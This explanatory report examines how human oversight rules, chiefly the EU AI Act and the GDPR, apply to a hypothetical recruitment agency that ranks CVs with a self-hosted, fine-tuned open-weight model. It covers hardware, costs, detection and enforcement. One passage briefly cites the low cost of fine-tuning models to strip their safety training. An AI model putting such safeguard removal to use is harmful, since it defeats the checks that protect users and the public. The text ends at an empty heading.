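# Enforcing human oversight requirements on self-hosted AI models

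## Human oversight rules and the firm that runs its own model

Human oversight is the supervision of an AI system by a person who can understand, correct, override or stop it. Legislators and professional bodies require it in hiring, lending, medicine, legal practice and other fields where a wrong decision can do someone lasting harm. Software can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases before anybody notices, and the people affected need someone with the authority to review the decision.

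The requirement takes three common legal forms. Some laws require the maker to design the system so that its users can follow what it is doing, recognise a bad result and stop the system. The EU AI Act does this for high-risk AI systems, which have either a listed sensitive purpose, such as selecting job applicants, or a safety function in a regulated product. The Act puts duties on both the provider, who develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it at work.

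Other laws let a machine score or recommend but require a person to act before a decision takes effect, an arrangement widely known as having a "human in the loop". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that seriously affect someone and are based only on automated processing. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, can make human review ineffective. A recruiter who confirms 200 machine-written rejections in a minute has formally decided each one but cannot have checked them properly.

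Finally, under review on request, an automated decision stands unless the person it affects asks a human to reconsider it. Colorado will grant this right from 2027 for consequential decisions, meaning those that affect access to work, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or public benefits. Review on request costs a firm little until somebody asks, and people who do not know that a machine took part are unlikely to ask.

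All of this assumes that an authority, a court or the affected person can find out how the decision was made. That is easy to imagine when a large, well-known company runs the system. It is harder with a self-hosted model, an AI model that runs on hardware its user controls, with no outside company handling the requests.

### How a small firm comes to have its own model

A firm that hosts its own model nearly always starts with one that someone else developed. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, defines open weights as trained weights that anyone can download and run. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. Open source also includes the training data and code. A firm can run a model without the data and code, but an auditor may need them to find out why the model prefers one applicant to another.

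Open-weight models from the leading laboratories are often far too large for an office to run, but three techniques let it run models that are nearly as capable.

Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained versions of two smaller models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, on answers from its R1 model, which in its original form needs several servers in a data centre. It then published the resulting models. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a review of what happens to AI regulation when models run on private machines, calls this a turning point because laboratories can now put much of a frontier model's capability into a smaller model. The laboratory pays for the distillation, and firms can download the smaller model for free.

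Quantisation rounds each parameter so that it takes fewer bits to store, which lets the model fit on cheaper hardware. Developers usually release parameters at 16 bits, and quantised versions use as few as 3. The lost precision reduces quality somewhat, though Sokhansanj judges quantised models adequate for typical uses. Quantising a model costs almost nothing, and volunteers and small companies often post quantised copies.

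Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples to fit a model to one task. A method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the cost low by changing only a small fraction of the parameters. The best-documented prices come from researchers who used fine-tuning to remove safety training, which is technically much like training a model to sort CVs. With 2024 technology, one team in Sokhansanj's review did this to a model of 70 billion parameters for under $200. Another needed 100 examples and one hour on a single consumer graphics card. More recently, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the price of removing safeguards from the newest open model of the Chinese company Zhipu at a few thousand dollars of computing. A firm that adapts a far smaller model to a routine office task should pay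 closer to the bottom of that range.

### A 20-person recruitment agency

A hypothetical recruitment agency with 20 employees fills office and warehouse jobs for local employers. Its location can change with the law under discussion. One employee who is good with computers downloads an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on the CVs of people the agency has put forward, each labeled by whether the client hired them. The agency runs the model on a workstation in the back office. When 2,000 people apply for a batch of vacancies, the model ranks them, and the agency sends the top candidates to its clients and rejection letters to everyone else.

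The hardware is modest. At 16 bits each, 32 billion parameters take 64 GB, more than a consumer graphics card holds. At 4 bits the sum is:

32 billion × 4 bits = 128 billion bits = 16 GB

The model also needs memory for the intermediate values it keeps for every token (a word or piece of a word) it has read. A typical model of this size has 64 layers, and each layer keeps two sets of eight lists of 128 numbers per token. That makes 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 = 131,072 numbers, or about 0.26 MB at 2 bytes each. A CV, the job description and the model's answer fit comfortably into 4,000 tokens, which need about 1 GB and bring the total to 17 GB. Common 4-bit formats keep some parameters at higher precision, which adds a few gigabytes, but the total still fits on a 24 GB gaming graphics card.

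The time depends on the length of the answers. Suppose each CV, with the job description and instructions, comes to 1,500 tokens, and the model replies with a score and a short reason in 200 tokens. If the card reads 500 tokens a second and writes 25, each CV takes 3 seconds to read and 8 to answer, so 2,000 CVs take a little over six hours. The agency can start the job at closing time and have the list by midnight. If the model first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each applicant, the run takes about 51 hours, roughly a weekend.

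A human reader is much slower. At two minutes per CV, one recruiter would need about 67 hours. An oversight rule that requires a person to look at every applicant imposes this expense, and the agency is equally tempted to avoid it whether the ranking runs on its own computer or someone else's.

The alternative is a hosted service, where the agency sends each CV over the internet to a model on a company's servers. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists that model, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The agency's 3 million input tokens would cost $6 and its 400,000 output tokens $4. Saving $10 a batch would not justify buying a workstation, so the agency would need one of the other reasons Sokhansanj lists, which include keeping confidential material in-house, avoiding a supplier's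 terms and price rises, and having a model fitted to its own business. For a firm that doesn't care strongly about these, the hosted service is cheaper and easier, which probably limits how many agencies will ever run their own model.

The table follows the process from the download to the rejection letter and lists who outside the agency can see each step.

| Step | On the agency's own workstation | With a hosted service |
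|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the model | The website that hosts the file and the internet provider can see a download. Neither learns its purpose. | The service has an account, a payment record and the agency's agreement to its terms. |
| Fine-tuning on past placements | Nobody. If the agency rents a machine for the job, the cloud company knows of the rental. | The service holds the training examples, if it offers fine-tuning at all. |
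| Receiving CVs | Applicants, and any job board or email company in between. | The same people. |
| Ranking 2,000 applicants | Nobody, as long as the workstation accepts no outside connections and its software sends no usage data. | The service can log every CV and every answer. |
| A recruiter checks the ranking, or does not | Nobody. | Nobody. |
| Sending the shortlist | The client sees names, and the method only if the agency explains it. | The same. |
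| Sending rejection letters | The applicant sees the result and whatever the letter discloses. | The same. |

When an outside service hosts the model, it creates an enforcement point at the start of the process and at the ranking, meaning a party through which an authority can check a rule and punish or block a breach. The service knows who its customer is and can suspend the account. Its logs could also show that 2,000 CVs went through one night. Together with 1,950 rejection letters dated the next morning, those logs would make a strong case that nobody read the CVs.

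But hosting makes no difference at the step that oversight rules are about. Neither a hosting company nor the regulator can see whether a recruiter weighed the ranking or simply accepted it, because that happens inside the agency. The evidence consists of the agency's own records, the time stamps on its email and the recollections of up to 20 people who work there. All of that exists with a self-hosted model too, although the agency alone decides whether to keep the model's logs.

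### What internet scans can find

The "nobody" entry in the ranking row has exceptions. In *Local LLM Privacy Risk*, Ganglani (2026) recorded the network traffic of Ollama, a popular free program for running models locally, and examined three ways this set-up can leak. Ollama's programming interface can be open to others, its owner can set it to listen on every network connection, and the chat application used with it can send usage data to the application's maker.

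Security researchers have used the first two to count machines from outside. The largest count, *Silent Brothers* by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. But 36% of the hosts appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. The models they ran were much like the agency's. Formats with 4 bits per parameter made up 72% of the quantisations observed, against 19% for 16 bits, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, somewhat smaller than the agency's model.

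Other counts differ widely. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack (2026) reports that a search that found 1,139 servers in September 2025 found more than 25,000 in April 2026, about 7,600 of them in the EU. Part of the increase comes from better indexing by the search engine. On 10 November 2026 the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 servers, according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick. Germany had the most, with 1,306, and more than half of all the servers showed signs of use by strangers. Together, these counts can't show a trend, because a single day's scan and a ten-month running total measure different things.

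More importantly, all of the scans miss the agency. By default, Ollama answers only requests from the machine it runs on, and a scanner sees it only after the owner changes that setting. The counts therefore cover people who made an unusual choice or a mistake, and leave out the ordinary workstation behind an office router. A hit also does not identify a firm. SentinelLABS could not determine the network type of between 16% and 19% of hosts, and an address in a telecom company's range may belong to a student or an accountant. Even with a full list of the models on a server, an inspector would not know whether the owner uses them to reject job applicants or to translate recipes.

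### What surveys and investigations can find

Surveys of firms give very different estimates of AI use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use among American businesses at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms use AI in a business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, so use is concentrated among larger employers. Yet Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 76% of the small businesses in its survey use AI and 14% have fully built it into their core operations. The Census samples are nationally representative, and question wording probably also contributes to the gap. An owner who occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot could fairly answer yes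 to a general question about AI and no to one about business functions.

These figures do not separate firms that use a hosted chatbot from firms that run their own model. *U.S. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025), from the trade association ACT, comes closer, with 27% of developers relying on open-source or local models and 66% on OpenAI's. The respondents make software, so the share using open-source or local models is surely lower among recruitment agencies. That category also includes open models on rented servers, which are not self-hosted in the sense used here.

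Payment data would avoid the vagueness of survey answers, and JPMorganChase has tracked small firms' adoption of AI through their purchases. But a free download leaves no purchase to track. The same problem appeared in the House committees' 2026 inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news agency report on the findings. Yet Airbnb, which runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, uses Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts, and DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

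The committees concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy but that "much of that use is hard to track". A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's models, and the public learned this only because an independent developer recognised the original.

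The inquiry is of limited use here. Its three case studies are large technology companies, and *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes their uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, none of which involves deciding whether a person gets a job. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes in a brief on Chinese open models that "measuring model adoption is inherently hard". The number of small firms that let a self-hosted model decide about people is therefore unknown and could be tiny. Claims that such firms have already overwhelmed regulators, or that none exist, are guesses.

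### How good the models are

The quality of open models is easier to measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days before each major open release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leader on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

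These figures are for very large models. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 GB at 4 bits each. Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about the AI market, gives 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Those would take up 1.4 TB. The agency's workstation holds 16 GB of parameters. The three-month gap therefore applies to a company with a rack of servers. The agency's own lag is longer, but neither Raschka nor Epoch AI measures by how much.

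There is a theoretical case that the lag will matter less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a standard scaling law, in which a model's prediction error L falls with the computation C spent on training it:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The second term is a floor that no amount of computing can get below, and each further step towards it takes more computing than the last. Gundlach and colleagues then compare a leading laboratory, whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). On these numbers, the laboratory's lead grows for a little over three years from the time the two budgets were equal, then shrinks as both approach the floor. The gap closes faster for a user who only runs models, because the price of running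 a model of a given quality has been falling at least ninefold a year.

The paper acknowledges a weak point in the argument, which holds for models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Laboratories now also train models by reinforcement learning and on data the models generate themselves, where there may be no such floor. The paper's own data are also mixed. Models at a fixed low price closed in on the best models, but a comparison by number of parameters, the measure closest to the agency's situation, was inconclusive and if anything showed a constant or widening gap.

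The agency probably does not need a frontier model anyway. Sokhansanj found in 2025 that local models were already good enough for summarising documents, answering questions and basic reasoning, and ranking CVs against a job description draws on much the same skills. The general indices do not measure whether a model ranks people fairly. A model fine-tuned on past placements learns whom the agency's clients used to hire, along with any prejudice in those choices, and can still score respectably on everything else. A weak or biased model falls under the same oversight duties as an excellent one and needs supervision more.

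### Whether the rules need a visible company

Sokhansanj argues from these facts that current AI governance frameworks "reflect the implicit assumption that models are centrally deployed". When a large company hosts a model, it can watch for misuse, filter answers, repair faults and cut off customers, and regulators have only a handful of companies to deal with. Releasing the weights gives the user these powers, and the user's changes leave no trace outside their own machine. To learn what a particular model is doing, an authority would have to monitor private computers, which Sokhansanj considers both impractical and a violation of individual rights. On this view, a European regulator would probably never see a local model derived from a high-risk model developed outside the EU.

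This describes the ranking step correctly, and the agency's table supports it, but it fits the agency's later steps less well. Sokhansanj examines the risks of election disinformation, malware and dangerous biology, where the user may be anonymous and has good reason to remain so. The agency cannot be anonymous, because it makes decisions about named people and has to send them out under its own name. Safeguards that a user can train away also matter less here, because safety training in a model does not make a recruiter read a CV.

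The reply to Sokhansanj begins with the fact that oversight duties in hiring fall largely on the business that uses the system, wherever the system runs. That business has an address, a bank account, contracts with clients, staff who may leave on bad terms, and 1,950 rejected applicants per batch. Governments already enforce many rules about conduct they cannot watch. Inspectors don't sit in on job interviews to listen for discrimination, but applicants complain, courts order firms to disclose documents, and former employees talk. Firms that know this behave somewhat better than they otherwise would.

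The House inquiry offers some support for the reply. Airbnb and DoorDash had no Chinese supplier for the committees to question, but this hardly mattered because the companies themselves handed over documents and briefed the staff. Sokhansanj's own remedies also support it. One is a safe harbour that would protect people who use local AI responsibly from liability, which is useful only if they could otherwise be held liable.

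The agency can be reached, but a breach may still go undetected. The committees knew which companies to write to, whereas the agency is one of many small employers. Its rejection letter reads like any other, and an applicant who suspects nothing has no reason to complain. If someone does complain, the outcome depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. If the law requires the agency to keep records of its human review and produce them on demand, running the model privately on a back-office workstation does not protect it, because failing to keep the records is itself a breach. But if an authority or an applicant must prove that nobody reviewed the decision, that privacy may be a complete defence. The EU AI Act, the GDPR, the New York City and Colorado laws, and the professional rules for lawyers, clinicians and banks each place the agency, or a firm like it, somewhere different between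 these two cases, and each can be used to test both positions.

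## The EU AI Act's duties on providers and deployers

The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for high-risk systems, which contain the oversight duties, do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed and partly changed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the wording that a recruitment agency in the EU will have to follow from December 2027.

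### Provider, deployer and "own use"

Article 3 of the Act defines a provider as a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is anyone "using an AI system under its authority". When an employer buys hiring software, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

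Putting into service means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The second case matters most to the agency because a firm that builds a tool and never sells or shares it still puts it into service when it first runs the tool on real applicants.

The Act excludes people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. A job seeker who runs the agency's model at home to polish a CV has no duties. A recruiter who takes 2,000 CVs home and ranks them on a gaming PC is working, so the exclusion doesn't apply. Either the recruiter or the agency is the deployer, depending on whose authority the recruiter acted under. An agency that knew about the ranking and sent out letters based on it would find it hard to deny that the recruiter acted under its authority.

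Article 2(8) excludes development and testing before a system goes into service, so the agency has no duties under the Act if it fine-tunes its model before then. But the rules on training data and documentation also cover that earlier work, so an agency that waits until launch to consider the Act will be late in meeting them.

None of these definitions depends on the size of the firm or who owns the computer. Moving the workstation abroad doesn't avoid the Act either, because it also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside the EU. The law firm Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) attributes this rule partly to a concern that firms could otherwise get around the Act by sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back only the result.

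### Why ranking applicants is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. The employment area includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", as the agency's model does.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make it hard for the agency to argue that its ranking is only preparation for a recruiter's decision. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains to employers that a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a human has the final word. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard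 reads the draft to mean that human involvement has no effect on the classification, although it is still needed to comply. Splitting the work between a program that scores CVs and another that sorts the scores doesn't help either, because the draft treats split designs as a whole.

Under the Act, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their performance at work. Scoring an applicant's CV against a job description closely fits that definition. A tool that only copied names and qualifications from CVs into a spreadsheet might qualify for the exemption from high-risk status, but the agency would still have to write down its reasoning and register the tool.

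The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue the guidelines, but a draft did not appear until 19 May, and the consultation on it closed on 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026). In September Slaughter and May still described the guidelines as a draft. The details could change, but the Commission cannot use guidelines to remove the rule on profiling, because it is in the Act.

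### How the agency becomes provider and deployer at once

The company that published the agency's model released a general-purpose model and never offered a hiring tool, so it is not the provider of the agency's ranking system. Two provisions make the agency the provider.

Article 3 directly makes the agency a provider, because the agency developed a system and put it into service for its own use. It is unclear whether it did so "under its own name or trademark", since a back-office script may have no name. If the lack of a name exempted the agency, the words "for own use" would hardly ever apply, because few firms brand a tool that no outsider sees. A court would more likely hold that a firm using its own tool in its own business does so under its own name, but no court has decided this.

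Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk, even if they don't put their own name on it. It also transfers them to anyone who puts their own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The article refers to systems, and a file of weights is only a component of a system. An agency that downloads a complete chat program and uses it to assess CVs therefore comes under Article 25. If it downloads bare weights and writes its own script, Article 3 is the better fit. In both cases the agency is also the deployer, because it uses the system.

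Neither route depends on where the model runs. An agency that instructs a hosted chatbot to rank applicants has probably changed the chatbot's purpose too, and has no hiring-software vendor to do the provider's work. If the agency instead buys a finished CV-ranking program and installs it on its workstation, the model is self-hosted but the vendor has done that work. The difficulty arises when a firm makes its own hiring tool out of a general model, which self-hosting makes easier to do and harder to detect.

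The original developer keeps some duties towards the agency. When Article 25 makes someone else the provider, the developer must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system", which it can presumably do in its licence. Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its components. Free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose AI models are not. In principle, the developer of an open-weight model therefore owes the agency an agreement. In practice, the agency downloads the model under a standard licence, and a firm of 20 people cannot make a large laboratory negotiate. The amended Act allows fines for breaching either duty, but this would help the agency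 only if an authority took an interest in one small downloader.

The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not help the agency. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, fall under the prohibited practices, or are subject to transparency duties. The agency has released nothing, and it uses its tool for a high-risk purpose. The exemption mainly protects people who publish general software, so there are fewer upstream parties with whom the agency could share its duties.

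Distillation has a similar effect. The Act's strictest duties on models apply only to those with "systemic risk", which the Commission presumes from the amount of computing used in training. Slaughter and May point out that the computing used to train the larger teacher model does not count towards the smaller student model's total. The developer of a distilled model that fits on an office workstation will therefore rarely have those duties.

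### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 is addressed to the provider. It requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy. As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

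- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or something similar.

The agency can meet some of these requirements easily. Closing the program stops an overnight run, and a recruiter can move an applicant up the list by hand. Understanding the model's limits takes more work, because the agency would need to measure how often the model ranks a suitable person near the bottom. It could, for instance, have recruiters grade 200 CVs without seeing the model's scores and then compare the results. To interpret a score, the recruiter needs to see the CV and the model's reasons next to it, so a list of names isn't enough. Awareness of automation bias is the vaguest requirement, and only experiments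 with reviewers can show whether being aware of the bias helps them catch more errors.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system have certain abilities, but it does not say how often they must use them. It requires two people to separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, such as their faces. It does not oblige a recruiter to read every CV or approve every rejection. The agency might comply by having one trained recruiter who checks a sample and the borderline cases and has real power to change the ranking. The 1,950 rejection letters dated the next morning would therefore not prove a breach on their own, though the agency would have trouble explaining them.

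Article 26 sets out the agency's duties as deployer. Before the first run, the agency must take measures to ensure that staff follow the instructions for use, and it must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and enough support. This can be difficult in an office of 20, because the employee who built the tool understands the model but may know little about recruitment, and a junior recruiter may not dare to overrule a ranking that the director likes. The agency must also ensure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, so far as it controls that data.

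The agency must monitor the system during use. If it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the agency must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority. The agency must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. This duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so it may not apply to a firm whose logs are held by a hosting company, but it does apply to an agency that runs the system on its own workstation. The logs need little storage. A batch of 2,000 applicants at 1,700 tokens each comes to 3.4 million tokens, or about 14 MB of plain text, so six monthly batches would take up around 80 MB.

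The agency must also tell applicants that it uses the system on them, even if the system only assists in the decision. Employers must separately inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. This rule would apply if the agency employed temporary staff itself and used the system to rank them for assignments. Article 86 gives applicants seriously harmed by a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right.

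Applicants cannot tell from a rejection letter alone whether AI was used. The duty to inform them addresses this. Once it applies, leaving out the information is a breach, and the letter is evidence of it. But an applicant still needs some reason to suspect that AI was used.

### Duties without a vendor

Several of these duties only make sense if someone else supplied the system. The table compares an agency that buys its ranking tool with one that builds it.

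| Duty | The agency buys the tool | The agency builds the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (Articles 13 and 26) | The vendor writes them, including accuracy figures and known risks, and the agency follows them. | The agency has to write instructions for itself. Until it does, its staff have nothing to follow. |
| Checks of training data for bias (Article 10) | The vendor does them. | The agency has to examine its own past placements. |
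| Built-in oversight (Article 14) | The vendor designs the display, the override and the stop function. | A script that prints a ranked list has only what the agency adds. |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The software writes them, and whoever controls them keeps them. | The agency has to set up the logging and keep the logs. |
| Conformity documents (Articles 11, 17, 47 and 48) | The vendor prepares the technical file and quality system, signs a declaration and adds the CE marking. | The agency prepares and signs everything itself. |
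| Registration (Article 49) | The vendor enters the tool in a public EU database, where the agency can look it up. | The agency has to register itself. Nobody else knows that there is anything to register. |
| Incident reports (Articles 26 and 73) | The agency informs the vendor and the authority, and the vendor reports too. | Only the agency can report. |

The agency is both provider and deployer, so every duty in the table still legally applies to it. But it has no separate provider with its own reasons to get the instructions right. Vendors need the CE marking to sell a system, and importers and distributors must check for it before passing the system on. An agency that never sells its tool does not go through these checks.

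The loss is smaller for the conformity assessment, the formal demonstration that a system meets the requirements. Providers of recruitment tools assess themselves under Annex VI. They verify that their quality system complies, examine their own technical documentation and confirm that the design matches it. No outside body reviews the result, so even a large vendor's CE marking rests on the vendor's own assessment. But the vendor makes its declaration to customers who can complain, while the agency keeps its own on file, as it must for ten years.

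Many small firms that build such a tool will probably not know that they are providers, and an employee who downloads a model and writes a script is unlikely to think of a quality management system. I expect more breaches to come from ignorance than from evasion.

### A central host or a separate vendor

Some parts of the Act are suited to a few large companies, which fits Sokhansanj's claim that AI governance frameworks assume central deployment. The rules for general-purpose models apply to the companies that develop those models, and the Commission enforces them through its AI Office. The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive power over most systems whose developer also made the underlying model.

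The claim fits the high-risk rules poorly. Those rules place their main duties on whoever builds a system for a listed purpose and whoever uses it at work, and "own use" covers a tool used only in-house. Firms must keep the logs that are under their control, which shows that the drafters expected either the builder or the user to hold them.

The Act's wording suggests that the drafters had a separate vendor in mind. Article 14 describes how the system "shall be provided to the deployer", Article 26 refers to the instructions "accompanying the systems", and a deployer who discovers a serious incident must inform "first the provider". A firm that is both provider and deployer therefore has to inform itself. Article 25 and the words "for own use" show that the drafters foresaw this case, but they provided no substitute for the separate vendor.

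The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If the failed assumption were central hosting, regulators would need some way to inspect private computers. The lack of a vendor is easier to address, because model publishers could supply test results and draft instructions for common high-risk uses, or the Commission could publish a template for firms that build their own tools.

### How an authority would find a breach

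National market surveillance authorities will enforce the high-risk rules against the agency. Under the EU's general product safety regime, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, their inspectors can demand documents, enter business premises and make unannounced visits. The AI Act also gives them full access to the provider's documentation and training data, and to the source code if the other evidence is insufficient. If an authority finds that a system breaks the rules and endangers people's rights, it can order the agency to correct or withdraw the system within at most 15 working days.

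A provider must demonstrate on request that its system complies, which largely places the burden of proof on the provider. If the agency has no technical documentation, declaration or registration, the authority can act on that alone, without showing that a recruiter ignored the CVs. Running the model on a private workstation is not a defence. However, the Act does not expressly require the agency to record which CVs a recruiter read or why they agreed with the model, so an agency with perfect paperwork and a recruiter who approves everything would be harder to catch than one with no paperwork.

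All of this starts only once the authority has a reason to look at the agency. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, and the authority must take the complaint into account. The EU's whistleblower directive protects employees who report a breach, and they may be the most promising source in a firm where 20 people know how the shortlist was made. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the agency's documentation through the authority and ask it to test the system.

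The EU database is less useful for this purpose. It will show the purpose of every listed system registered and its provider's name and address, so it will contain the firms that tried to comply. An authority can use it to check firms that have claimed an exemption. The authority cannot use it to find an agency that never registered, but once someone else has identified the agency, the missing entry easily proves the failure to register.

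There is little reason to expect many inspections from the national authorities. Each member state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025 and give them enough permanent, expert staff. Enforcement began a year later, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), but Denmark had still not named a national supervisor. Danes therefore had no national route for complaints, as the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). In October, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reported criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

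Staff numbers for the national authorities are harder to find. The 36 people counted in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) work in the Commission's unit for evaluating models, which will not inspect recruitment agencies. Member states report their authorities' staff and budgets to the Commission every two years, but Article 70 does not require anyone to publish the reports. A Commission review due by August 2028 must cover these staff and budgets.

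### What a fine would cost the agency

The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the provider's or deployer's duties. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies. If the agency turns over €3 million a year, its maximum fine is €90,000.

Suppose that proper oversight means the agency reads 500 of the 2,000 CVs in each monthly batch. At two minutes per CV and €30 an hour, this takes about 17 hours and costs €500 a batch, or €6,000 a year. The agency saves that amount by skipping oversight, so the maximum fine of €90,000 outweighs the saving only if the yearly chance of paying it is above 6,000 / 90,000, or about 7%. Authorities will rarely impose the maximum on a small first offender, and a smaller fine would have to be more likely to outweigh the saving.

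Most small employers face less than a one-in-fifteen chance of an AI inspection each year, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. The calculation leaves out the cost of an order to stop using the tool, lost clients, and claims for damages under other laws. It also assumes that the agency weighs the risk of a fine, which it can't do if it has never heard of Article 25.

### The new timetable and the relief for small firms

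The Digital Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The rules now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to products from 2 August 2028.

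The agency also benefits from some relief, though it keeps its oversight duties:

- It can prepare its technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission still has to create.
- It can follow a simplified version of the quality management rules, if it has no partner or linked companies. The original Act reserved this for firms with fewer than ten employees, so the agency would not have qualified.
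- Its fines have the lower cap.

The Act expressly keeps the requirements on risk management, data, logs, human oversight and incident reporting in full, whatever the size of the firm.

Technical standards are meant to make these requirements concrete. If a provider follows a harmonised European standard, its system is presumed to comply. A provider that has not applied such a standard must describe in detail in its documentation how it met each requirement. A finished standard would help a 20-person agency most, since a large vendor can pay lawyers and engineers to do that work. Delays to the standards were a main reason the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025.

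A transitional rule in Article 111 may matter more to the agency than all the relief. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in service before the new start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An agency that starts using its ranking tool in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. Self-hosting makes this easier because a downloaded model stays the same until its owner replaces it, whereas hosting companies regularly retire old models. The Act does not define a significant change in design. Swapping in a new model probably counts, but retraining the old one on another year of placements is harder to classify. The best evidence of when the tool went into service would be on the agency's own computer.

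A rejected applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR until December 2027, and after that for any tool that Article 111 of the AI Act excludes. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and puts its duties on the agency, regardless of who built the model.

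## The right to human intervention under the GDPR

The GDPR puts its main duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The agency is the controller of its applicants' CVs, whether it sends them to a hosted service or ranks them on its own workstation. Article 22, which covers automated decisions, has applied to firms of every size for long enough that we can see what a duty of human involvement achieves in practice.

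### The rule and its exceptions

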